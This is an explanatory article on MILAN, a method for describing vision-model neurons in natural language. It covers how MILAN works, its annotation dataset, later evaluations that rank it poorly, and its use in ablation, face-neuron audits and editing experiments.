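# MILAN: automatically describing the neurons of vision models in natural language

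## How does MILAN turn a neuron's activity into a sentence?

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) is a method for describing in short English phrases what individual neurons in a computer vision model respond to. It was developed by Evan Hernandez, Sarah Schwettmann, David Bau, Teona Bagashvili, Antonio Torralba and Jacob Andreas, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They presented it in a 2022 paper, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which was an oral presentation at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In one of the paper's examples, a neuron in a scene classifier responds to grass only when animals are nearby, and MILAN labels it "grass around animals". A later comparison, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), lists MILAN as the first method to describe neurons with a generative language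 model.

### Neurons and the first automatic labels

A vision model is a neural network, a stack of layers that each compute new numbers from the output of the layer below. In a convolutional layer, learned filters slide over the image. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a channel, with high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. Interpretability researchers usually treat one channel as one neuron, or unit, and call its value at a given position its activation.

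Training, rather than a person, determines what these neurons respond to by setting the weights of their filters. People can learn very little from reading the weights of a deep layer, so researchers look for what the images that most activate a neuron have in common. Sometimes the common feature is obvious. For example, one neuron in a network that classifies places responds to table lamps, though the training labels named only places.

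Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this inspection. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, and they marked the regions above that level. They then compared those regions with every labelled concept by intersection over union (IoU):

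IoU = (pixels in both the active region and the concept) / (pixels in either)

The sums run over the whole dataset, and a perfect match scores 1. The neuron takes the name of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04, a low threshold. Bau and colleagues also had evidence that it makes sense to name single neurons. When they mixed the 256 neurons of one layer by a random rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer, the number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%.

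Many neurons fit no single label. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, joined Broden's labels into formulas with AND, OR and NOT. Their beam search starts from single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", but the longer formula showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Another neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. The formulas also revealed polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic.

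Both methods choose from a concept set, a fixed list of labels, so neither can name a feature that isn't on the list. When Bau and colleagues asked people to check the labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of them in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. Neurons in early layers respond to simple patterns, and Broden had few good names for those. Mu and Andreas hit the same limit with a neuron that responds to vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and a person has to work out the common feature from that.

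### From a neuron to an exemplar set

MILAN drops the concept set and composes its description word by word. Like Network Dissection, it starts from the inputs that excite the neuron. If f(x) is the neuron's activation on an image patch x, the exemplar set is

E = {x : f(x) > η}

That is, E contains every image patch the size of the neuron's receptive field on which the activation exceeds a threshold η. Listing every such patch is impossible, so Hernandez and colleagues approximate the set with the 15 images that activate the neuron most. Each image comes with an activation mask, which marks the regions where the activation exceeds η. They set η at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations.

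The examples on Hernandez and colleagues' project page include a neuron in ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, whose images contain birds and poles. For a neuron in the second layer of AlexNet, the masks highlight horizontal lines along the lower edges of objects. This pattern is easy to put into words, but it would be an odd entry in a list of objects and textures.

MILAN receives only the 15 masked images, not the neuron's weights or its connections to other neurons. It can therefore be applied to almost any vision model that can supply images and masks, but its descriptions don't cover what the neuron does at weaker activations. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that these image regions do not fully characterise a neuron's function. They defend using them because earlier researchers had used the same kind of evidence successfully, for instance to find images that would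 fool a classifier.

### Choosing the description

An ordinary captioning model, trained on human descriptions, would output the description d that maximises p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe the exemplar set E as d. Its descriptions would often be accurate but generic, because people's descriptions often are. For example, an annotator described one AlexNet neuron's images as "text", when the neuron responds specifically to text on screens. Hernandez made the same point about dogs in MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*. Many neurons in a classifier detect dogs in some way, so "dog" is accurate for all of them but gives little information about any one. He wanted descriptions more like "the left side of ears on German shepherds".

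Captioning models make this bias worse. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) took the five most common captions in a training set, such as "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and paired them with images they did not describe. For 73% of the images, a strong captioning model gave at least one of these wrong captions a higher probability than it gave to one of the correct human captions.

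MILAN corrects for this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

pmi(d; E) = log p(d|E) − log p(d)

The second term, p(d), is the probability that a person would use the description d, regardless of the neuron. PMI therefore measures, on a log scale, how much more likely a description is for this exemplar set than for neurons in general. A description that suits every neuron equally well scores zero, even if it is accurate.

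Used alone, PMI produces bad English. A phrase can have a low p(d) because it is specific or because it is garbled, and the formula rewards both. It also discourages common function words such as "the", which appear in descriptions of every kind of neuron. Hernandez and colleagues borrowed a remedy from Wang and colleagues, who had scaled down the penalty for common phrases by a factor λ (lambda). The result is weighted PMI:

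wpmi(d) = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

The formula reduces to plain captioning at λ = 0 and to pure PMI at λ = 1. Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2 in all their experiments, a practical choice with no deeper justification. Because the formula equals (1 − λ) log p(d|E) + λ pmi(d; E), this setting gives captioning four times the weight of PMI. Wang and colleagues tuned λ separately for each combination of captioner and language model, and their best values ranged from 0.1 to 1.0.

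To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the exemplar set shows grass near animals and three candidate descriptions have the probabilities below. The last three columns give each candidate's score, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Candidate (invented figures) | Probability for this neuron, p(d\|E) | Probability for any neuron, p(d) | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
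|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 | 0.69 |
| "grass around animals" | 0.06 | 0.0005 | −2.81 | −1.29 | 4.79 |
| "grass animals grass" | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | −9.21 | −5.99 | 6.91 |

Plain captioning gives "animals", because people would write it more often. At λ = 0.2, "grass around animals" scores highest because it is only slightly less likely than "animals" for this neuron but a hundred times rarer across neurons in general. With these numbers, it scores highest for any λ between about 0.11 and 0.75. Above that range, the garbled phrase scores highest, as it does with pure PMI.

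MILAN cannot score every possible string of words, so it searches in two stages. First it runs a beam search using the captioning model alone, which builds phrases one word at a time, up to 15 words, and keeps the 50 most likely after each step. Then it scores the final 50 candidates by weighted PMI and outputs the best. The first stage further helps keep out garbled text, since a string like "grass animals grass" would probably never reach the final 50. But it also discards a precise description if the captioning model gives it a very low probability, even if the description would have scored well on weighted PMI.

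### The captioner and the language model

Two separate neural networks compute the two probabilities. For p(d|E), Hernandez and colleagues adapted the image captioner from *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), which was built to describe single photographs. In the original design, a convolutional network converts the photograph into a set of feature vectors, one for each location in the image. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a running state from one word to the next, then writes the caption. Before each word, an attention mechanism assigns every location a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The LSTM then predicts the word from the previous word and the weighted average of the vectors.

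MILAN has to describe what the marked regions of 15 different images have in common, so Hernandez and colleagues changed the input to Xu and colleagues' model but kept most of the part that generates words. Each feature vector now represents a whole image from the exemplar set instead of one location within an image. MILAN therefore shifts its attention among the 15 images as it generates the description.

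To make the vector for an image, MILAN passes the image through ResNet101, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The weights of this classifier stay frozen. MILAN takes the output of the first convolutional layer and of all four later stages, because early layers carry colour and texture while late layers carry objects and scenes. It resizes the activation mask to fit each output, multiplies the two together, and adds up the result over all positions:

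pooled value of a channel = sum over positions of (mask × channel output)

This leaves one number per channel, 3,904 in all, which MILAN joins into a single vector. Places outside the mask contribute nothing directly, but some information about them still gets through, because ResNet101 processes the whole image before MILAN applies the mask, and each value in its deeper layers depends on a wide area of the image. Hernandez and colleagues intended this, because they wanted MILAN to attend mostly, but not exclusively, to the active regions. For example, if a neuron responds to grass near animals, the mask may cover only the grass, and MILAN would need information about the surroundings to mention the animals.

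The captioner was trained to predict the human descriptions word by word, until its output on held-out data stopped improving. MILAN also keeps a penalty term from Xu and colleagues that discourages the captioner from ignoring any of its inputs. The term originally spread attention across the parts of a photograph, but in MILAN it spreads attention across the exemplar images, which suits a task where the phrase has to fit the whole set.

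The model for p(d) is simpler. It is a two-layer LSTM trained only on the text of the human descriptions, without the images. It estimates the probability of a phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Because of its training data, a "common" phrase here is one that is common in descriptions of neurons rather than in everyday English.

### The human descriptions behind both models

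Existing caption datasets were unsuitable because they describe the overall scene in one photograph. Training MILAN requires descriptions of what certain regions in several images have in common, including edges, colours and textures, so Hernandez and colleagues collected a new dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, from the neurons of seven vision models.

| Model | What the model does | Training images | Neurons described |
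|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | classifies images | ImageNet | 1,152 |
| AlexNet | classifies images | Places365 | 1,376 |
| ResNet152 | classifies images | ImageNet | 3,904 |
| ResNet152 | classifies images | Places365 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | generates images | ImageNet | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | generates images | Places365 | 4,992 |
| DINO | learns image features without labels | ImageNet | 1,200 |

Places365 is a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coastlines. DINO is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them together. The other six networks are convolutional. DINO's neurons in the dataset are the first 100 units in each of 12 fully connected layers.

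The counts in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* add up to 20,272 neurons, but its project page lists 17,000 neurons and nearly 60,000 descriptions. Three people described each neuron, so 17,000 neurons would have only 51,000 descriptions. The paper's figure fits the number of descriptions better.

The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They needed at least 100 approved tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 95%, and they had to pass a short test by choosing the best description for each of two neurons from a model outside the dataset. For each neuron, workers saw 15 images with the active regions highlighted and this instruction: "In one sentence, summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images." They were also told that the regions might all show the same thing or several different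 things, and not to mention the highlighting. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08, or $9.60 an hour, which was above the US federal minimum wage. Payments to workers for the whole dataset totaled roughly $4,900.

Workers saw each neuron by itself, so nothing prompted them to say how it differed from the others, and "text" was a reasonable answer to the question they were asked. The comparison with other neurons comes only later, through p(d).

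The human descriptions average 4.5 words and use 4,597 different words in all. Their wording varies with layer depth. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives fall from 24% of the words for the first layer to 10% for the fifth, while nouns rise from 38% to 46%. This fits the usual view that early layers respond to colour and pattern and later ones to objects.

MILAN's descriptions are shorter than the human ones it learned from. Across 51,585 descriptions of neurons held out from training, Hernandez and colleagues found an average of 2.7 words each and a vocabulary of 1,002 distinct words. Adjectives were about twice as frequent as in the human descriptions. MILAN's output is usually a short noun phrase, and it uses a much narrower range of words than the human annotators did, even though its objective favours specific descriptions.

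## How accurate are the descriptions?

Most neurons in a vision model have no known correct description, so researchers have evaluated MILAN's descriptions in several indirect ways: comparing them with what people wrote about the same images, comparing them with the class names of a classifier's final neurons, having paid workers rate them, and testing how the neuron responds to images outside the exemplar set. MILAN matched human wording better than earlier methods in its developers' tests, but it usually ranked at or near the bottom in later tests by other researchers.

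### Agreement with human descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's phrases with the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS using BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. BERTScore uses a language model to turn every word into a vector, matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. This captures the similarity between "dogs" and "puppies", which a count of identical words would miss.

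In the main test, MILAN trained on every network in the dataset except one and then described the neurons of the network left out. The test covered four classifiers this way and compared MILAN with Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations and MILAN's own captioner without the PMI term.

| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning without PMI | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
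| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN scored highest on all four networks. The PMI term raised its score by between 0.01 and 0.08, with an average of about 0.05. More than half of MILAN's lead over Network Dissection came from the captioner alone.

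The older methods were at a disadvantage in this test. MILAN was trained on descriptions from workers who followed the same instructions as those who described the held-out neurons, so it had learned their phrasing. Network Dissection outputs a single label, and Compositional Explanations outputs a logical formula, which doesn't resemble a worker's sentence much even when it is right. Hernandez and colleagues also ran Network Dissection without its texture labels, which probably hurt it in early layers. They attributed the very low scores of Compositional Explanations to its smaller vocabulary and the complexity of its formulas.

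They then tested how well MILAN transfers to neurons unlike those in its training data.

| Trained on neurons from | Tested on neurons from | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | DINO, a vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet models | Places365 models | 0.30 |
| Places365 models | ImageNet models | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN, an image generator | 0.34 |
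| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

For comparison, MILAN scored between 0.28 and 0.52 when the training and test neurons came from the same network, and it scored highest on BigGAN. Testing on a different network usually lowers the score, but MILAN still works to some extent on a new architecture or task. Its score on the vision transformer is particularly encouraging because the training data for that test contained only convolutional networks.

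MILAN makes some bad mistakes that the averages don't show. It labelled one AlexNet neuron "noodle dishes", although some of the neuron's images showed brass instruments. An annotator described the same images as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". For a BigGAN neuron that responds to sea life, MILAN gave the vague description "similar color patterns". For a DINO neuron, the activation masks marked a crowd, but MILAN described the athletes nearby. It left out the cupcakes when describing a polysemantic neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. One of its randomly sampled descriptions reads "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", stopping there because it reached the length limit.

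Descriptions can get a high BERTScore without being varied or detailed. MILAN's phrases are shorter and less varied than people's. It got one of its best scores, 0.47, on held-out neurons of the AlexNet trained on Places365, where it used only 46 distinct words to describe 137 neurons. Hernandez and colleagues described these experiments mainly as a "sanity check" of the captioner and language model, and argued that the real test of an interpretability tool is whether people can act on its output.

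### Problems with the human descriptions

The human descriptions are an unreliable standard. Hernandez and colleagues measured how well the three people who described each neuron agreed with one another, and the average BERTScore was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. MILAN's descriptions matched the human ones more closely than the human ones matched each other. For the ResNet152 trained on Places365, the scores were 0.31 for MILAN and 0.17 between people.

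A captioner trained on thousands of descriptions, like MILAN, learns the typical way to describe a set of images, and a typical phrase is likely to be closer to each person's answer than those answers are to each other. MILAN can therefore agree with the annotators more than they agree with each other without describing neurons better than people do. Annotators can also disagree without being careless. For one ResNet152 neuron, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could be reasonable descriptions of the same 15 images, but they share almost no words.

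Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, showed how much this matters for comparing methods. They compared their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, which uses general-purpose captioning and language models, with MILAN and with CLIP-Dissect, which picks labels from a concept set. From the ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, they chose 103 neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. They measured closeness to the human descriptions with BERTScore and with the text encoders of CLIP and MPNet. They then added a trivial baseline that labeled every neuron "depictions".

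| Description | CLIP similarity | MPNet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

"Depictions" beat every real method on all three averages, though Describe-and-Dissect narrowly beat it on two of the measures in the last of the four layers. The ranking of the real methods also varies by measure. These BERTScores are on a different scale from those of Hernandez and colleagues, so the two sets can't be compared.

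Bai and colleagues concluded that MILANNOTATIONS is too noisy to serve as ground truth for ranking methods. Their sample was small and came from one network, but they picked neurons with relatively consistent descriptions, which should have made the task easier. The similarity measures are probably part of the problem too, since a bland word can score as fairly similar to many different phrases. Hernandez and colleagues did not test a constant label as a baseline, so it is unclear how close a single generic phrase could have come to MILAN's 2022 score.

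### Neurons with a known answer

Researchers know what the neurons in a classifier's final layer are for, because each one computes the score for a single class. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used this layer to test their method against MILAN and Network Dissection. They described the 1,000 final neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and used MPNet to measure how close each description was to the class name, with identical texts scoring 1. MILAN averaged 0.279, slightly below Network Dissection's 0.295, while CLIP-Dissect reached 0.526 when it chose from the 20,000 most common English words. When they used CLIP's text encoder to measure closeness instead, MILAN scored slightly higher than Network Dissection, but CLIP-Dissect still scored highest.

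The test favors methods that choose descriptions from a list, since the list may contain the class name or something close to it. When Oikarinen and Weng gave CLIP-Dissect the 1,000 class names as its list, its score rose to 0.975. Bai and colleagues considered this advantage unfair and compared only MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect, which both write their own descriptions. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.459 against MILAN's 0.279, so the word list can't fully explain MILAN's poor result.

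MILAN was also at a disadvantage because a final-layer neuron has one activation for the whole image, with no active region to mark, and MILANNOTATIONS contains no such neurons. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well MILAN describes the hidden neurons it was designed for.

Oikarinen and Weng also tested descriptions of hidden neurons. For each image, they found the neuron in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, then guessed the image's class from that neuron's description alone. They guessed correctly for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. No method could be expected to score very high, because the most important neuron often does something other than detect the class. The test also favors labels that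 sound like class names, and MILAN's tend to be broader. In one of their examples, a version of MILAN trained only on ImageNet models labelled a bus neuron "vehicles", the kind of generic label that PMI was supposed to prevent.

### Ratings by crowd workers

Bai and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge descriptions of hidden neurons directly. The descriptions covered 800 neurons sampled from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For each neuron, three workers saw the ten images that activated it most, rated four descriptions from 1 to 5, and picked the best one. Bai and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the responses because the worker's pick was not among the descriptions they had rated highest.

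| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

A rating slightly above 3 is not far above what random labels can get. In a similar crowd study of CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng included some labels drawn at random from the word list, and workers rated these 2.61 on average.

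However, the choice of images probably worked against MILAN. Bai and colleagues showed workers the images with the highest average activation across the whole picture, whereas MILAN uses the images with the highest activation at any single point. A neuron that responds strongly to a small detail can have quite different top images under the two rules. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that MILAN's own rule would probably have suited it better, but say that no choice would suit every method. They also asked whether each description fitted most of the images, while MILAN describes only the marked regions of each image. These choices may explain some of the gap, though it is hard to say how much.

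### Tests on new images

The final-layer test and the crowd study both come from Tsui-Wei Weng's laboratory at the University of California San Diego, which developed CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. A group based mainly in Berlin and Potsdam has tested MILAN in a different way. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, fed each description to an image generator and checked whether the resulting pictures activated the neuron. Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen ordinary photograph:

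AUC = (pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more) / (all pairs of a generated picture and a photograph)

A perfect description should score 1 and a useless one about 0.5. Kopf and colleagues checked this on final-layer neurons, where the correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random ones scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

Kopf and her co-authors then tested the methods on 50 neurons from a late layer of each of six models. MILAN's average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, close to chance. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and INVERT, which builds its labels from a dataset's own class names, scored between 0.73 and 0.96. INVERT's high scores are not surprising, because it chooses labels by maximising AUC and Kopf and some of her co-authors had also developed it, but CLIP-Dissect, which came from another laboratory, did about as well.

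The most serious objection to this result is that a correct description gets a low score if the image generator draws the wrong thing. MILAN often produced phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard for image generators to draw, even though a person would understand "white areas". Kopf and colleagues accept that this probably lowered MILAN's scores significantly, but they add that a good explanation should be easy to understand. MILAN also labelled some neurons "nothing", which would score poorly with any image generator.

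In another experiment, Bai and colleagues used real photographs instead of generated images. For each class in three image datasets, they found the hidden neuron whose description was closest to the class name, and measured how well its activation separated that class from the rest. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance, the neurons chosen using MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.59 and 0.65, and those chosen using Describe-and-Dissect's scored between 0.70 and 0.74. MILAN's descriptions therefore carried some information about the neurons, but less than Describe-and-Dissect's.

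Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, later published as *Beyond Top Activations*. The paper also comes from Weng's laboratory, but the method that scored best was not one of those discussed above. Using all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, they calculated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of what its description named. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimated whether the description applied to each image.

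MILAN came last of the eight methods that give each neuron a single simple description. Its correlation was 0.092 on a late layer of ResNet-50 and 0.019 on a late layer of a vision transformer. MAIA, a later system that several of MILAN's developers helped build, scored 0.140 and 0.150. Linear Explanations scored highest, at 0.241 and 0.297.

The vision transformer result deserves little weight. MILAN takes a grid of activations as input, but each neuron in the transformer had only one activation per image, so Oikarinen and colleagues had to fill the grid with that number. They note that this may partly explain the low score. SigLIP may also handle abstract phrases poorly, as image generators do. The ResNet-50 result is stronger evidence, though it covers only one late layer.

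Oikarinen and colleagues then paid people to check the descriptions, but only for the five methods that had done best, so MILAN has no human score from this test. In the final version of the study, three workers judged each of 180 images for every combination of neuron and description. Even the best method reached a correlation of only about 0.2. MILAN performs poorly compared with other methods, and no method's descriptions predict a neuron's activations well.

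### What the top images leave out

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most earlier human studies measured only recall, the share of strongly activating images that a description covers. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the description "animals" fits all its top images and gets a perfect score, although most pictures of animals don't activate it. Recall tests therefore don't reward MILAN for choosing more specific phrases, which is the purpose of its PMI term. MILAN still did poorly on the correlation test, which does reward specificity.

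Descriptions can also fail at weaker activations. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of a neuron's activations and compared them with CLIP-Dissect's labels. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider ranges were only loosely related to them. Colour labels fitted the wider ranges better than object labels did. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because each class makes up exactly 0.1% of ImageNet's validation set, so even a perfect detector for one class would run out of matching images beyond the top 0.1%. MILAN's descriptions probably have the same weakness, because its 15 exemplars come from the extreme top of the range.

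The choice of dataset matters too. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on exemplars have known shortcomings, and cite *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. That paper found that the top sentences for a neuron in a language model could suggest one clear concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. The same could happen with a vision model if the photographs used to find exemplars cover only part of what a neuron responds to.

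All these tests concern what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's output. A description could be right about every image even if the neuron had almost no effect on the model's decisions. Researchers can only measure that effect by changing the neuron's activation and observing the result. Some later work on language models uses such interventions to score explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) includes "intervention scoring", which assesses how interpretable the effects of altering a feature are.

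## Do the descriptions help people analyse, audit and edit models?

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to work out which kinds of neuron a classifier depends on, check models trained on photographs with blurred faces, and make a classifier less reliant on written labels. Andreas told MIT News that researchers were "still a long way off" from a general way of helping people decide when and how to deploy AI systems. These experiments are a more limited test of usefulness, because MILAN's developers searched and sorted the descriptions, and no outside users took part. The editing experiment gives the best evidence that the descriptions were useful, though the gain was modest.

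### Which neurons a classifier depends on

In the first experiment, MILAN described 1,024 neurons in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, from the first convolutional layer and the four later stages. Hernandez and colleagues scored each description in seven ways. Four scores counted its nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions. The others measured its length, the depth of its grammatical structure, and the largest distance between the word vectors of any two of its words, which is high when a description names unrelated things. For each score, they ablated the neurons from the highest-scoring down, setting another 2% of them to zero at each step and measuring accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. For comparison, they ablated the neurons in five random orders.

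Accuracy fell much faster than in the random runs when the first neurons removed were those described with many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly when the first neurons removed were those whose descriptions contained very different words, such as "vases" and "fossils". MILAN concludes that neurons for attributes and spatial relations are relatively important to the model, and that neurons for dissimilar concepts are less important.

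Differences between layers could also explain the result. Adjective neurons are most common in early layers and dissimilar-word neurons in late ones, and ResNet18 has 64 channels in its first layer but 512 in its last stage. Each 2% step removes about 20 neurons. A random step takes about one of these from the first layer and ten from the last stage, but a step that took all 20 from the first layer would remove nearly a third of its channels, and every later layer depends on that layer's output. Removing early neurons could therefore hurt accuracy badly regardless of their descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues describe the comparison runs only as random and mention no matching by layer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a neuron's description from the effect of its position.

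Bai and colleagues later ran a similar test one layer at a time, using Describe-and-Dissect on Tile2Vec, a network that analyses aerial photographs of land. In each layer, they removed either the neurons whose descriptions resembled no other neuron's or neurons chosen at random. The neurons with unusual descriptions made up between 23% and 59% of the layer. They then retrained the classifier that uses the network's output. Accuracy was between 71.1% and 72.0% after removing the neurons with unusual descriptions, between 69.0% and 71.0% after random removal, and 71.6% for the intact network. The descriptions helped identify dispensable neurons within a layer, but accuracy was only 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points higher than with random removal, partly because retraining lets the classifier adapt to the loss. The test used a different description method and a different property of the descriptions,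 so it doesn't confirm the result about adjectives.

### The cut-and-paste attack

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that neurons with dissimilar words in their descriptions make a model easier to fool. To illustrate, they picked a neuron whose description mentioned both animals and vehicles. It feeds directly into the final layer and strongly influences three classes there: "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". Following a method from Mu and Andreas, they took three validation images containing nothing the neuron detects and pasted in objects that it does detect. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the model predicted the unrelated class "amphibian".

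However, "amphibian" in ImageNet's 1,000 classes means an amphibious vehicle. Frogs, newts and salamanders have their own classes. Predicting an amphibious vehicle after someone pastes in a military vehicle is a much more reasonable mistake than predicting a frog. The neuron may well be polysemantic, since it also influences "hermit crab", but this example doesn't show that a vehicle led the model to predict an animal. Even without this problem, a few hand-picked images for one neuron could only show that such attacks are possible, not that they usually depend on neurons of this kind.

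### Face neurons in models trained on blurred faces

The audit used a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, which *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) introduced to protect the privacy of people who happen to appear in the photographs. Only three of the 1,000 classes are types of people, but 17% of the images contain at least one face. Yang and her co-authors located the faces with an automatic detector, had crowd workers correct the results, and then blurred the faces. Networks trained and tested on the blurred images lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average.

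Hernandez and colleagues compared 12 networks trained on ImageNet with blurred faces to the same 12 architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet. They used MILAN to describe the same neurons in each pair, using exemplar images with unblurred faces. They then searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected every match by hand. They found 213 face-selective neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred faces, a drop of one third.

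Several neurons in the blurred models seemed to prefer female or Asian faces, though not exclusively. Hernandez told MIT News that this was a hypothesis. The abstract of his thesis makes a stronger claim, referring to neurons "sensitive to protected categories like race and gender", while the published paper's abstract refers only to "human faces". The narrower wording fits the evidence better, because the paper illustrates the preferences with the top images of two neurons and doesn't measure how strongly those neurons respond to each group. If most of the large, clear faces in the available photographs were women's, an ordinary face detector's top images could also show mostly women.

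Some unblurred faces remained in the training images, although Hernandez said that the blurred models "have never seen a human face before". Yang and colleagues checked 20 categories they expected to be difficult and found that the corrected annotations still missed about one face per 50 images. In the three worst categories, including volleyball, they missed five per 50. The error rate over the whole dataset should be much lower. Blurring also leaves the general shape and colour of a face visible, and ImageNet contains many animal faces. The missed faces, the blurred faces or the animal faces could have produced neurons that respond to clear human faces. Testing the neurons on animal faces and blurred human faces would help separate these explanations.

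The totals of 213 and 142 include only the face neurons that the search found. Manual inspection removes false matches, but it can't recover a face neuron that MILAN described as "people" or "hair", or described wrongly. If MILAN misses a larger share of the face neurons in one group of models than in the other, the comparison is biased. For example, if the search had found 60% of the face neurons in the ordinary models but only 50% in the blurred ones (invented figures), the true totals would be 355 and 284, and blurring would have removed a fifth of them instead of a third. The ordinary models also came from a standard software library and the blurred ones from Yang and colleagues, so other differences in training could explain some of the gap.

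Hernandez and colleagues introduced the audit by asking how far blurring reduces models' reliance on images of people. Counting neurons doesn't measure reliance, because a network can compute a feature without using it to choose a class. They didn't ablate the face neurons or alter the faces in test images to see whether predictions changed. The accuracy results of Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring reliance. Blurring barely reduced accuracy for most classes, but top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 8.7 points for masks and 8.9 points for harmonicas. Blurring a face also hides part of these objects, so those drops don't show that the models were using the faces themselves.

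Yang and colleagues blurred faces to protect the people in a public dataset, and they warned that blurring gives no formal guarantee of privacy. The face neurons don't mean that the blurring failed in this purpose, because a neuron that responds to faces in general doesn't identify anyone. The audit did show that a model trained on blurred images can still develop features that respond to faces, which someone planning to use such a model might want to know.

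### Deleting neurons that respond to written labels

The third experiment concerned a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Hernandez and colleagues trained a new ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each. They wrote the name of the correct class in the top-left corner of half the images, which gave the model a shortcut. In the 1,000 test images, the written name was random and usually wrong. The model classified 69.9% of images correctly when they had no misleading text, but only 58.8% when they had random class names written on them.

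MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons contained "text", "word" or "letter". Hernandez and colleagues removed each of these neurons on its own to measure how much accuracy fell on validation images. They then removed them cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had lowered accuracy least.

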